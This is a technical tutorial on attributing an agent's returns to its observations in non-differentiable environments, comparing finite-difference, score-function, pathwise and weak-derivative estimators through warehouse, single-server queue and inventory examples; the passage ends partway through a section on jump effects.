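# Attributing an agent's returns to its observations when the environment cannot be differentiated

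## What is being asked, and three ways to estimate a derivative by simulation

In reinforcement learning and control theory, an agent is a program that repeatedly takes in information about an environment and acts on it. People who run agents often want to know which part of that information, such as a gauge, pixel or line of text, accounts for how well or badly things went. They could use calculus to get a first answer if the environment were a differentiable formula, but most environments are not. An analyst can run a warehouse simulator, a video game or a website many times but gets no derivatives from it, and so has to estimate any measure of sensitivity from the runs themselves. Statisticians and operations researchers have worked on that problem since the 1950s, mostly to tune systems that they could only simulate.

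For example, a warehouse controller reads a stock gauge every morning and orders enough of one product to bring the shelf up to 60 units. The delivery arrives before the doors open, and customer demand for the day is uniformly random between 0 and 100 units. Each unit ordered costs €2, each unit left on the shelf overnight costs €1, and each unit of unmet demand costs €10.

The gauge reading is the *observation*, which is the numbers, pixels or text that the agent receives at one step and uses to choose its action. The order-up-to-60 rule is the *policy*, which turns observations into actions or, if the agent randomises, into probabilities of actions. The *return* is the sum of rewards, possibly discounted, from a given step to the end of the episode. Here an episode lasts one day and the return is minus the day's costs. A *rollout* is one run of the agent from a given starting point. The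 warehouse is a *black-box environment* if the analyst can run it to get samples but cannot get derivatives or transition probabilities, which are the chances of each next state given the present state and action.

### Two questions about one gauge

Suppose the gauge shows 20, and someone asks how the day would have gone had it shown 30. The answer depends on whether the shelf changes along with the gauge. These are the expected costs of the day:

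| | Gauge shows 20 | Gauge shows 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Shelf holds 20 | €178.00 | €197.50 |
| Shelf holds 30 | €149.50 | €158.00 |

When the shelf holds 20 units and the gauge reads 20, the controller orders 40 more for €80. On average, 18 units then stay on the shelf overnight and demand for 8 goes unmet, which brings the expected cost to €178. If the gauge had read 30 while the shelf still held 20, the controller would have ordered only 30 units, customers would have gone short more often, and the expected cost would have risen by €19.50. This is the *effect through the policy*, because the agent's observation changes while the true state stays the same. If the shelf had also held 30, the controller would have ordered ten fewer units than in the original case and still opened with 60, saving €20. This is the *effect through the state*. The two effects have opposite signs, even though the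 gauge reads ten units higher in both cases.

The mix-up is easy to make from records. If the gauge always works, the warehouse's logs contain only days on which the reading matches the stock on the shelf. A regression of return on reading then gives a slope of plus €2 per unit. But near a reading of 20, each extra unit on the gauge lowers the return by €1.40 through its effect on the controller's decisions.

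The effect through the policy has a clean definition. Let $s_t$ be the true state at step $t$, $o_t$ the observation and $G_t$ the return from that step on. Then

$$J(d) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G_t \mid \text{true state } s_t,\ \text{agent sees } o_t + d\,\right]$$

is the expected return when someone adds $d$ to what the agent sees at step $t$ and leaves the environment alone. In the warehouse, $J(0) = -178$ and $J(10) = -197.5$. (For text, "adding $d$" has to mean swapping in other text.) If the agent has no memory, the definition becomes

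$$J(d) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid o_t + d)\, Q(s_t, a),$$

where $\pi(a \mid o)$ is the probability that the policy picks action $a$ on seeing $o$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. The perturbation $d$ appears in $\pi$ and nowhere else. The environment comes in through $Q$, which one can sample by running it. An agent that remembers what it saw breaks the second formula, though not the first, because the altered reading then bears on later actions too.

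Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, formalize the same separation. They add an adversary to the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent acting step by step in a random environment. The adversary shows the agent another state $\nu(s)$ in place of the true state $s$. The agent draws its action from $\pi(a \mid \nu(s))$, but the next state depends on the true $s$ and that action. They give the example of a car that plans its route from its GPS position. An error in the coordinates doesn't change where the car is, but it can make the car drive into a wall.

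Their adversary acts at every step, whereas $J(d)$ involves a change at only one, but one of their theorems is useful in both cases. It bounds the loss in expected return by a constant times the largest change in the agent's action probabilities, so an input that cannot change those probabilities has no effect through the policy. The bound is numerically weak. With a discount factor of 0.99, the constant is about 19,800 times the largest absolute reward, but no two expected returns can differ by more than 200 times that reward. The bound therefore gives no information once the action probabilities can change by more than about one percentage point.

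Researchers who explain the outputs of prediction models ran into the same confusion. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, used separate symbols for an object's true features and the numbers fed to the algorithm, so that one can discuss changing the numbers without changing the object. One of their examples is a function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ whose two binary inputs are always equal. Learning that $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected output from one half to one, but setting $x_2$ by hand does nothing because the function ignores it. The warehouse counterpart is a second gauge that sits on the same shelf but is never read by the controller. Its readings track the return as well as the first gauge's, but they have no effect through the policy.

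Either question can be the right one, depending on the purpose. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compares settings that suit each. People who want to change a model's prediction need to know what the model responds to, while scientists looking for the real drivers of an outcome may do better with a method that follows the correlations in the data. A manager needs the effect through the policy to decide whether to repair the gauge, and the effect through the state to estimate what ten more units on the shelf are worth.

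Estimating the effect through the state requires more knowledge, because whatever left the shelf fuller may also affect today's demand. If slow trade yesterday left the ten extra units, demand may be slow today as well, and the €20 figure would then be wrong. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) makes the corresponding point about prediction models: work that aims at the real outcome has to account for the causal relations among the true features, whereas the approach of Janzing and colleagues needs only the relation between inputs and output. Computing $J(d)$ likewise doesn't require knowing why the shelf holds what it does.

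### From a derivative to an attribution

An *attribution* divides a return, or a difference in return, among the parts of an observation. A difference is measured from a *reference input*, a neutral observation such as a gauge at its usual level or a blank screen. Janzing and colleagues list completeness as one condition for such schemes, which requires the shares to add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the output at the actual input $x$ minus the output at the reference $x'$.

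Completeness alone is easy to satisfy. If there are two gauges and the controller never reads one of them, an attribution that gives each gauge half the total is still complete. A *faithful attribution* meets a stricter requirement, that its numbers match how expected return changes when someone changes the observation and runs the environment.

A correct derivative can fail that test. In the warehouse, suppose the reference reading is 30 and the shelf holds 20 units. The correct reading of 20 then adds €19.50 to the day's return compared with the reference, but multiplying the derivative at 20 by the ten-unit distance gives only €14. The figures differ because the slope steepens from −1.40 at a reading of 20 to −2.50 at 30. Integrated gradients, which Janzing and colleagues describe among earlier work, averages the derivative along the straight line between the two inputs before multiplying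 by the distance. The average slope is −1.95, which gives €19.50. But the analyst now needs derivatives at several points along the line, and each one requires rollouts in a black-box environment.

### Where the parameter sits

Here $\theta$ is the quantity whose influence we want to measure (for an attribution, one component of $d$), $X$ is the random draws in a run, and $Y$ is the resulting return. There are three standard ways to estimate the derivative of the expected return with respect to $\theta$.

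The finite-difference estimator is

$$\frac{Y(\theta + h) - Y(\theta)}{h}.$$

Nudge the quantity by $h$, run again, and see how far the result moved.

The score-function estimator, also called the likelihood-ratio or REINFORCE estimator, is

$$Y(X)\,\frac{\partial \ln f(X;\theta)}{\partial \theta},$$

where $f(X;\theta)$ is the probability, or probability density, of the draws. If the draws that a larger $\theta$ would make more likely tend to come with high returns, then a larger $\theta$ is good for the return.

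The pathwise estimator is

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,Y\big(X(\theta; u)\big),$$

where $u$ stands for the underlying random numbers. Hold the luck of one run fixed and ask how that same run would have shifted. People in simulation call it infinitesimal perturbation analysis (IPA), and people in machine learning call it reparameterization.

Which of them applies depends on where the parameter enters the simulation (Fu, 2005, *Stochastic Gradient Estimation*). The score function suits a parameter in the probability distribution of the draws. The pathwise estimator suits a parameter in the sample path, meaning the calculation that turns random numbers into a return. The same parameter can sometimes be put in either place. For example, suppose a random service time $X$ has an exponential distribution with mean $\theta$. If we describe $X$ by its density, $\frac{1}{\theta}e^{-x/\theta}$, then $\theta$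 is in the distribution. If we instead compute $X = -\theta \ln u$ from a uniform random number $u$, then $\theta$ is in the path. The service times have the same distribution either way, but the derivative estimators differ.

In the warehouse, $d$ is in the path. When demand falls short of the stock, a reading one unit higher saves €3 because the warehouse buys and stores one unit fewer. When demand exceeds the stock, it saves the €2 purchase but loses €10 on a disappointed customer, a net loss of €8. These cases have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, so the true derivative is their average, −€1.40. The calculation is easy for someone who knows the cost rules, but a black-box environment does not reveal them.

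Fu uses "black box" more strictly than is needed here, to mean that the analyst knows nothing of the simulation's mechanics, including its input distributions, and may not alter how it runs. Under that definition, Fu and Henderson (2017) conclude in *History of Seeking Better Solutions, aka Simulation Optimization* that finite differences are basically the only option. An agent in a black-box environment is an easier case because the agent is outside the box. Whoever owns the policy knows its action probabilities and can usually differentiate them. Baxter and Bartlett (2001) explain in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* that the observation goes into a randomised policy, the policy picks a control, and the probability of each next state is then a fixed function of that control. The unknown transition probabilities therefore drop out of the derivative. If the warehouse controller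 added a little random noise to its orders, $d$ would enter through the distribution of the order, and the score function would need only returns from the warehouse.

L'Ecuyer (1989), in *A Unified View of Infinitesimal Perturbation Analysis and Likelihood Ratios*, turned this mobility of the parameter into a single formula. Let $\omega$ be whatever the analyst chooses to regard as the random element of the simulation, $P_\theta(\omega)$ its probability, and $h(\theta,\omega)$ the return once $\omega$ is given. The estimator is

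$$\nabla_\theta h(\theta,\omega) + h(\theta,\omega)\,\nabla_\theta \ln P_\theta(\omega).$$

If $\omega$ is the list of uniform random numbers, its probability does not depend on $\theta$, so the second term vanishes and the pathwise estimator remains. If $\omega$ contains enough of the transformed quantities, such as the actual service times, that the return no longer depends on $\theta$ once $\omega$ is given, the first term vanishes and the score-function estimator remains. An analyst can also put some draws in one form and some in the other. In a black-box environment, the analyst does not have all of these choices because the environment's internal draws are hidden, but can still treat the agent's own random choices either way.

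### Bias, variance and the number of rollouts

An estimator's *bias* is the difference between its average over many repetitions and the true derivative, and an estimator with zero bias is called unbiased. Its *variance* measures how far single estimates scatter around that average. We also count the rollouts each estimator needs, because we assume that runs are computationally demanding, as Fu explicitly does for the whole field.

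A smaller step $h$ reduces the bias of a finite-difference estimate but increases its variance. *A Review of Sequential Decision Making via Simulation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the rates for the one-sided version: the bias shrinks in proportion to $h$, while the variance with independent runs grows like $1/h^2$. In the warehouse, where the derivative is −1.40, a ten-unit step gives −1.95 on average and a one-unit step gives −1.455. But a day's return has a standard deviation of over €110, so a single estimate from two independent days with a one-unit step has a standard deviation of about €160. Reducing the standard error to €0.10 would take about 2.6 million pairs of days.

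With *common random numbers*, both runs in a pair face the same demand. The standard deviation then falls to about 5.4, and roughly 2,900 pairs are enough. This requires the analyst to control the environment's randomness, and Fu warns that merely reusing the random seeds is typically not effective, since the two runs can end up using the same random numbers for different purposes.

The number of simulations needed also grows with the size of the observation. For $n$ parts, one-sided differences need $n+1$ settings and two-sided differences need $2n$, so a picture of 100 by 100 pixels needs at least 10,001, each with enough rollouts to average out the noise. Simultaneous perturbation, which shifts all parts at once in random directions, needs only two runs for any $n$. Fu considers it of limited use for sensitivity analysis, because a single estimate may look odd for any one component and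 only the average over many repetitions is accurate. This matters less for optimisation, which does that averaging over its successive steps, than for attribution, which needs each component to be accurate.

The score function and the pathwise estimator can each give a full set of derivatives from a single run, and both are unbiased under suitable conditions. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example where the score function fails. If $X$ is uniform between 0 and $\theta$, its mean is $\theta/2$, so the true derivative is $+\frac{1}{2}$. The score function returns $-\frac{1}{2}$ on average, because $\theta$ moves the edge of the range of possible values and the formula leaves out the effect of that movement. The same error would occur for an agent that chose its orders uniformly between zero and a limit set by the gauge.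 The pathwise estimator instead goes wrong when a small change makes the return itself jump.

The usual complaint about the score function is its high variance. Glynn (1987), in *Likelihood Ratio Gradient Estimation*, showed that when the parameter affects every transition of a simulated system, the variance can be expected to grow linearly with the length of the run. L'Ecuyer traces this growth to the number of random draws whose distribution depends on the parameter, and suggests keeping that number small. For the derivative of $J(d)$ it is small, because if the agent has no memory, only one draw, the action at step $t$, depends on $d$. But the noise in everything that happens after step $t$ still enters through the return. A standard remedy is to subtract a constant, the *return baseline*, from the return before multiplying by the derivative of the log-probability. As Mohamed and colleagues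 show, that derivative averages to zero, so the subtraction adds no bias, and a well-chosen constant can reduce the variance considerably. In the warehouse one would subtract something near −178, so that days with ordinary returns contribute little to the estimate and unusual days contribute more.

### How the methods arrived

Finite differences entered stochastic optimisation with a 1952 paper by Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz. Several groups derived the score function independently in the 1960s. Mohamed and colleagues cite work from 1967 on the design of stable nuclear reactors, and Baxter and Bartlett cite papers by Aleksandrov, Sysoyev and Shemeneva in 1968 and by Reuven Rubinstein in 1969. Perturbation analysis began separately, in the late 1970s according to Wardi, Cassandras and Cao's *Perturbation Analysis* (2017). According to Fu and Henderson, it grew out of work on transfer lines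 for the carmaker FIAT, under a contract to Draper Labs, and Larry Ho and colleagues made it an active field in the 1980s. In the same decade Glynn, and separately Martin Reiman and Alan Weiss, developed the likelihood-ratio method for queues and other random processes. L'Ecuyer's *A Unified View of the IPA, SF, and LR Gradient Estimation Techniques*, published in a journal in 1990, explains how the two approaches fit together. Ronald Williams published the score function for reinforcement learning under the name REINFORCE in 1992, and the pathwise estimator became popular in machine learning in 2014 as the reparameterization trick.

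## A single-server queue: three estimators against a known answer

A queue with one server is a good place to try the three estimators, because an exact formula gives its average delay. Suppose customers come to a ticket counter at random, on average one every two minutes, and a single clerk serves them in order of arrival. The gaps between arrivals and the service times both have exponential distributions, and the mean service time is $m$ minutes. Queueing theorists call this an M/M/1 queue. In the long run, the mean time a customer spends at the counter, waiting and being served, and its derivative are

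$$\frac{m}{1-0.5m} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{(1-0.5m)^2}.$$

At $m = 1$ the mean time is 2 minutes and the derivative is 4. If the clerk takes one second longer on average, the average customer leaves four seconds later. One of those seconds is the customer's own service, and the other three are extra waiting behind others.

As in an agent's episode, a change at one point in the queue propagates through later events until something stops it. The queue has no agent and no observation, and $m$ takes the place of $\theta$.

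### Following a delay down the line

Let $X_i$ be the service time of customer $i$, $A_{i+1}$ the gap between the arrivals of customers $i$ and $i+1$, and $T_i$ the total time customer $i$ spends at the counter. Lindley's recursion, which dates from 1952, links one customer to the next:

$$T_{i+1} = X_{i+1} + \max(T_i - A_{i+1},\, 0).$$

If customer $i$ is still there when customer $i+1$ arrives, the newcomer waits for the remaining $T_i - A_{i+1}$ minutes. Otherwise the newcomer goes straight to the clerk.

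For the pathwise estimator we differentiate this recursion. With each service time again written as $X = -m\ln u$, its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-\ln u$, which equals $X/m$. The gaps do not depend on $m$. Lindley's recursion then gives

$$\frac{dT_{i+1}}{dm} = \frac{X_{i+1}}{m} + \begin{cases} dT_i/dm & \text{if } T_i > A_{i+1},\\ 0 & \text{if } T_i < A_{i+1}.\end{cases}$$

Here are four customers with $m = 1$, starting from an empty counter (times in minutes):

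| Customer | Gap since last arrival | Service time | Wait | Time at counter | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Customer 2 has to wait for customer 1, so lengthening the first service also delays customer 2, and customer 2's derivative is 0.8 + 1.2. Both delays also carry over to customer 3. By the time customer 4 arrives, the clerk has been idle for 1.2 minutes, which would absorb any small delay, so the sum starts again from zero. The average derivative is 1.85. As a check, making every service 1% longer raises the average time at the counter from 1.25 to 1.2685 minutes, a slope of 1.85.

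A *busy period* is a stretch during which the clerk works without a break. Within one, the derivative for a departing customer is the total service time since the busy period began, divided by $m$. In *Stochastic Optimization by Simulation*, L'Ecuyer, Giroux and Glynn (1989) computed the average derivative by recording how long the server had been busy at each departure, averaging those times and dividing by the mean service time. The method needs no second run and no knowledge of how arrivals are distributed, but the analyst must know that delays pass from customer to customer in this way and that service times scale in proportion to $m$.

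### Why the average comes out right

The pathwise estimator is unbiased only if we can swap the order of averaging and taking a limit, which is not always allowed.

Swapping the derivative and the average is allowed here because $T_i$ has no jumps. With the random numbers fixed, $T_i$ is a continuous, piecewise linear function of $m$. It has a kink at the value of $m$ where a customer who used to find the clerk free first has to wait, but the wait starts from zero, so the two pieces meet. The slope of each piece is a sum of some of the numbers $-\ln u_1, \dots, -\ln u_i$, so it can't exceed the sum of them all. The ratio $[T_i(m+h) - T_i(m)]/h$ therefore lies between 0 and that sum for every $h \neq 0$, and the sum has a finite mean, $i$. The dominated convergence theorem says that if random quantities converge to a limit and are all bounded in absolute value by one quantity with a finite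 mean, their averages converge to the average of the limit. So the pathwise estimator is unbiased for any fixed number of customers. Fu's 2005 survey gives the same argument for general systems, which is to show that the result is continuous and piecewise differentiable in the parameter and then bound the slope.

We can check this by hand for customer 2. The expected wait is $0.5m^2/(1+0.5m)$, whose derivative at $m=1$ is 5/9. The pathwise derivative of the wait is $X_1$ if customer 2 has to wait and zero otherwise. Customer 2 waits with probability 1/3, and in those cases the first service lasts 5/3 minutes on average, so the pathwise derivative also averages 5/9.

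Continuity is usually the hard part. Glasserman (1991), in *Structural Conditions for Perturbation Analysis Derivative Estimation*, found a condition for it that one can check without calculus. If two events can happen in either order, both orders must leave the system in the same state. For example, if one customer is at the counter and leaves at almost the same moment as the next arrives, one customer is there afterwards whichever event comes first. Krivulin (1993), in *Unbiased Estimates for Gradients of Stochastic Network Performance Measures*, reached similar results by algebra, showing that in networks with fixed routes one can build every completion time from service times using only maximum, minimum and addition, which are all continuous. In other systems a change of order makes the result jump, and *Differentiable Discrete Event Simulation for Queuing Network Control* (2024) handles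 these by smoothing.

The kink leaves the first-derivative estimate correct but makes the second-derivative estimate wrong. *Augmenting Automatic Differentiation for a Single-Server Queue via the Leibniz Integral Rule* (Fu, 2026) gives an example in which the first service lasts exactly $\theta$ minutes, with $\theta$ below 1, and the gap before the next arrival is uniform between 0 and 1. The second customer's expected wait is $\theta^2/2$, so its second derivative is 1. In any single run, the slope of the wait is either 0 or 1 and doesn't change under a small shift in $\theta$, so differentiating twice gives 0 every time. Automatic differentiation, the software that computes derivatives of programs, also gives 0. Fu's correction adds the squared first derivative times the probability density of an arrival just as the service ends, which restores the missing 1. The correction requires the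 analyst to know the distribution of the arrival gaps.

This argument does not fully account for the number 4, which is a long-run value. In a run that starts with an empty counter, the expected derivative is 1 for the first customer and 14/9 for the second, and it climbs gradually to 4. For large $N$, its average over the first $N$ customers is about $20/N$ below 4. *Infinitesimal Perturbation Analysis Estimates for Moments of the System Time* (1990) shows that the estimator is also unbiased for the M/M/1 queue in steady state.

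### Weighting runs by how long the services were

For the score function we put $m$ in the distribution of the service times. The logarithm of the exponential density is $-\ln m - x/m$, and its derivative with respect to $m$ is $\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{x}{m} - 1\right)$. Service times are independent, so their densities multiply and the derivatives of the logarithms add. If $\bar T$ is the average time at the counter over $N$ customers, the estimator is

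$$\bar T \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{X_j}{m} - 1\right).$$

With $m=1$ the sum is the total service time minus its expected value. The four services in the table add up to 4.2 minutes, 0.2 more than expected, so the estimate is 1.25 × 0.2 = 0.25. The pathwise estimate from the same four customers was 1.85. Both estimators have the same mean, but the score function estimator does not calculate how one customer delays another. That effect enters the estimate only because runs with long services also tend to have long delays.

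That correlation is hard to detect in a long run. Each term in the sum has a variance of 1, so the sum has a variance of $N$, while $\bar T$ settles near 2. The variance of the product is therefore about $4N$. For 10,000 customers, the standard deviation is 200 around a true value of 4. The pathwise estimate has a variance of about $480/N$ in this queue, so its standard deviation for the same number of customers is 0.22.

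A return baseline stops the variance from growing with the length of the run, but doesn't make it shrink. If we subtract 2 from $\bar T$, the remainder has a variance of about $36/N$, which cancels the growth of the sum. The product then has a variance of about 52 however long the run is, so a single estimate is off by about 7. In practice the analyst would also have to estimate this baseline. Many short runs are better than one long one, but short runs have the start-up bias. With 100 customers per run, the estimates average 3.8.

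Glynn avoided this dilemma by cutting the run where the counter is empty. A customer who arrives then finds the system as good as new, and nothing that happened earlier has any bearing on what follows. Simulation people call this *regeneration*. Let $\eta$ be the number of customers in a busy period and $Q$ their total time at the counter. The long-run mean time per customer is $E[Q]/E[\eta]$, which in our queue is 4/2. By the quotient rule its derivative is

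$$\frac{1}{E[\eta]}\left(\frac{dE[Q]}{dm} - \frac{E[Q]}{E[\eta]}\,\frac{dE[\eta]}{dm}\right) = \frac{12 - 2\times 2}{2} = 4.$$

The score function can estimate both derivatives on the right from the services of one busy period at a time. A busy period has two customers on average, so the sums stay small, and averaging over many busy periods reduces the error at the usual rate. A ratio of averages is slightly biased, but the bias disappears as the number of busy periods grows.

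Regeneration needs a state that the system returns to reasonably often. If the clerk is busy 90% of the time, a busy period has ten customers on average, and some have hundreds. *Unbiased Derivative Estimation for Stationary Mean of Parameterized Markov chains* (Wang and Rhee, 2024) proposes a score-function estimator that doesn't need regeneration. It runs two copies of the system until they reach the same state and uses the difference between them. The paper reports that this estimator is nearly as efficient as the pathwise estimator on slowly mixing systems, where the effects of the starting point take long to fade. The method needs the probability density of any one-step transition and its derivative, which a black-box environment doesn't provide for its own transitions.

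Attributing a return to one observation is more like changing the mean of one service time than changing all of them. Fu's 2026 paper treats this case for the pathwise estimator. If only the first customer's mean changes, the delay $X_1/m$ carries over unchanged to everyone in the first busy period and to nobody after it. If the return is the total time 1,000 customers spend at the counter, its derivative with respect to that mean is 3, with 1 from the first customer and 2 from those behind. The score is now the single term $X_1 - 1$, but it multiplies a total of about 2,000 minutes, most of which does not depend on the first service. The standard deviation of the estimate is about 2,000 without a baseline and about 190 with one. Even with the baseline, a standard error of 0.3 would require about 400,000 runs. If the analyst stops at the first idle moment and uses $Q - 2\eta$ as the return,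 the estimate's standard deviation is 8.5. But this requires knowing when the first service has stopped affecting the return, and an environment that never returns to a fresh state has no such point.

### Simulating two settings

Finite differences require only that the analyst can set $m$ and run the queue. On the exact curve, a forward difference from $m = 1$ with step $h$ gives $4/(1-h)$. A central difference, which runs the queue at $1+h$ and $1-h$ and divides the difference by $2h$, gives $4/(1-h^2)$. With $h = 0.1$ these are 4.44 and 4.04. For small steps the biases are about $4h$ and $4h^2$. The central difference is less biased because the curvature errors on the two sides cancel.

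Noise pushes the other way. Suppose we make $n$ pairs of independent runs and the average time from one run has variance $\sigma^2$, roughly the same at both settings. The central difference then has a variance of $\sigma^2/(2nh^2)$, so its mean squared error (squared bias plus variance) is about

$$16h^4 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2nh^2}.$$

For the central difference, the mean squared error is smallest at $h = (\sigma^2/64n)^{1/6}$, where it equals $3(\sigma^2/n)^{2/3}$. The typical error, its square root, shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$. For the forward difference, the mean squared error is $16h^2 + 2\sigma^2/(nh^2)$, and both the best step and the typical error shrink like $n^{-1/4}$. The typical error of an unbiased estimator with finite variance shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many runs for an unbiased estimator, eight times as many for central differences and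 sixteen times as many for forward differences.

Suppose we can simulate at most two million services in our queue. The typical error is then roughly 0.06 for central differences with the best step (about 0.09), roughly 0.3 for forward differences, and 0.016 for the pathwise estimator.

Lam, Li and Zhang (2020), in *Minimax Efficient Finite-Difference Stochastic Gradient Estimators Using Black-Box Function Evaluations*, show that central differences are essentially the best way to combine runs. They assume only a bound $b$ on the noise variance and a bound $a$ on how far the curve can deviate from its quadratic approximation, in effect a bound on the third derivative. Among schemes that run the simulation $N$ times at any settings and take a weighted sum of the results, none has a smaller worst-case mean squared error than $(3a^2b^2/16)^{1/3}N^{-2/3}$, and central differences with the right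 step attain it. Nonlinear schemes can't improve on the rate either. A root mean squared error that shrinks faster than $N^{-1/3}$ therefore requires extra information about the curve or the system, or control over the random numbers.

The best step size for a finite difference depends on the third derivative and the noise, and an analyst still trying to estimate the first derivative is unlikely to know either. *Near-Oracle Robustification of Finite-Difference Stochastic Gradient Estimators via Cheap Pilot Calibration* (2026) estimates both from a small preliminary batch of runs. One test uses an M/M/1 queue with arrival and service rates both equal to 4 to estimate how the total time at the counter of the first ten customers changes with the arrival rate. The true derivative is 0.946. At a sample size of 1,000, using the preliminary batch reduced the mean squared error to 0.13, compared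 with 0.36 or more for steps based on fixed guesses. The root mean squared error was still about 0.36, or 38% of the true derivative.

### Using the same luck twice

With common random numbers, each customer arrives at the same time in both runs and has the same $u$ behind their service time, so the two runs differ only by the effect of $m$. The 1% check on the four customers worked this way and reproduced the pathwise derivative exactly. The variance of the estimate no longer grows without bound as $h$ shrinks, so the analyst can make the step small enough for the bias not to matter. L'Ecuyer and Perron (1994), in *On the Convergence-Rates of IPA and FDC Derivative Estimators*, proved that under the usual conditions for the pathwise estimator, one-sided and two-sided differences with common random numbers also converge like $n^{-1/2}$, provided the step shrinks fast enough. For a single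 parameter, then, an analyst who controls the randomness can get nearly everything the pathwise estimator offers without knowing Lindley's recursion, though this takes a second run.

As Fu warned, starting both runs from the same seed is typically not enough, because a typical simulator draws its random numbers from a single stream in the order it needs them. When someone arrives, it draws the gap until the next arrival, and when a service starts, it draws the length of that service. Suppose two people are at the counter, and in the first run the one at the window leaves just before a third person arrives. The next number in the stream then sets a service time, and the number after it sets an arrival gap. In the second run services take slightly longer, so the third person arrives before the first has left, and the first of those two numbers sets the gap while the second sets the service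 time. A short service may become a long one, and from then on the runs have little in common, however small $h$ is.

At a single counter, using one random number stream for arrivals and another for services solves the problem. Larger simulators need a separate stream for every purpose, and often a way to start both runs from the same point in the middle of an episode. L'Ecuyer and colleagues explain that starting mid-episode requires saving the state of the random number generators, the list of scheduled events and a full copy of every data structure the program has created. They found that general simulation packages usually could not do this, so the user had to write code for each model.

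### A fourth option: weak derivatives

Another way to handle a parameter in the distribution is to use what simulation researchers call a *weak derivative*. The derivative of a density is negative in places, so it is not itself a density, but we can write it as a constant times the difference of two densities. For exponential service times with mean $m$, the constant is $1/m$, and the difference is the density of the sum of two independent service times minus the original density. To estimate the effect of the mean of one customer's service time, we run the queue once with an ordinary service time for that customer and once with a second, independent service time added. We then subtract the first result from the second and divide by $m$.

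If the parameter affects every service, the method repeats this for each customer and adds up the results. According to Fu, this generally takes two separate runs per affected draw, or 20,000 runs for 10,000 customers, though one can often simplify the calculation. Unlike the variance of the score function estimator, the variance of this estimator does not grow with the length of the run. The method looks far more attractive when only one draw depends on the parameter, such as an agent's action at a single step, because two runs are then enough for one estimate.

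### What happened in experiments

The most thorough published comparison on this queue is the one by L'Ecuyer and colleagues. They did not measure errors in the derivative itself. They used each estimator to find the best mean service time when slow service costs customers time and fast service costs money. Their program repeatedly estimated the derivative of the total cost and moved the mean service time a little in the direction that lowers it. Customers arrived at a rate of 1 per unit of time, and three different prices for speed put the true optimum at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. (With the optimum at 1/2 this is our queue with time measured in two-minute units, and the derivative of the mean time is again 4.) Each method had ten runs of a million services. The table gives the root-mean-square distance between the final answers and the true optimum:

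| Estimator | Optimum 1/6 | Optimum 1/2 | Optimum 5/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathwise | 0.0005 | 0.0022 | 0.026 |
| Finite differences, common random numbers | 0.0005 | 0.0024 | 0.028 |
| Finite differences, independent runs | – | 0.031 | – |
| Score function, cut at idle periods | 0.0012 | 0.0045 | 0.074 |
| Score function, not cut | 0.024 | 0.029 | 0.052 |

With only ten runs per entry, the small gaps between the first two rows are not meaningful. The larger gaps agree with the theory. Common random numbers reduced the error of finite differences by a factor of about thirteen. Cutting at idle periods greatly reduced the score function's error when the server was often idle, but at a load of 5/6, where busy periods are long, the version without cuts had slightly lower error. In a second experiment with 100 runs of two million services, the pathwise estimator and synchronised finite differences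 again had about the same variance, and the score function with cuts had about four times as much.

Applying the score function to shorter stretches of simulation reduced its scatter but exposed its bias. When the stretches grew only with the cube root of the number of steps taken, the answers had a standard deviation of 0.012 but were typically 0.021 from the optimum.

Later theory supports the ranking of the two single-run methods. *On comparison of steady-state infinitesimal perturbation analysis and likelihood ratio derivative estimates* (2023) derives explicit formulas for both in the steady-state M/M/1 queue and proves that the pathwise estimator has the smaller variance. Glynn had already written in *Likelihood Ratio Gradient Estimation for Stochastic Systems* (1990) that the pathwise method is often more accurate but typically harder to apply.

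Synchronised finite differences failed when L'Ecuyer and colleagues based each difference on just five services. The answers had a standard deviation of only 0.0014, but they clustered around 0.65 instead of 0.5. Both runs in a pair started from the same saved queue, so the difference measured the effect of slower service on the next five customers but not the longer queue that slower service would already have built up. They proved that with one service per difference, the answer drifts to the slowest service allowed. The pathwise estimator worked even with one service at a time, because it carried the length of the current busy period over from one estimate to the next.

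The same thing happens when someone restarts an environment from a saved state and changes what the agent sees from then on. Restarting gives exactly the right quantity for $J(d)$, where only the observation at step $t$ changes. But if a gauge has been reading ten units too high all month, restarting leaves out any effect the earlier wrong readings have had on the stock.

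## Inventory orders and queueing networks: when a small change causes a jump

At the ticket counter, a slightly longer service delays later customers slightly or not at all, so the pathwise estimator gives the right answer there. In many other systems, a slight change can have a large effect. If a shop reorders whenever its stock falls below 20 kg, a few extra grams on the shelf can determine whether a delivery comes that night. With the random numbers held fixed, such a change usually has almost no effect but occasionally has a large one. A derivative taken along each run misses these large effects, however many runs the analyst averages.

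### One random variable, generated in three ways

Whether a run jumps can depend on how the programmer turns random numbers into the quantities of interest. Fu's 2005 survey has a small example, a variable $X$ that is uniform between 1 and 2 with probability $\theta$ and uniform between 0 and 1 otherwise. Its mean is $\theta + \frac{1}{2}$, so the true derivative is 1. Here are three ways to generate it, where $U$ and $U'$ are independent uniform random numbers between 0 and 1:

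| Program | $X$ if $U \le \theta$ | $X$ if $U > \theta$ | Average slope | Jump as $\theta$ passes $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 + U'$ | $U'$ | 0 | +1 |
| B | $1 + U/\theta$ | $(U-\theta)/(1-\theta)$ | −1 | +2 |
| C | $2 - U/\theta$ | $(1-U)/(1-\theta)$ | +1 | 0 |

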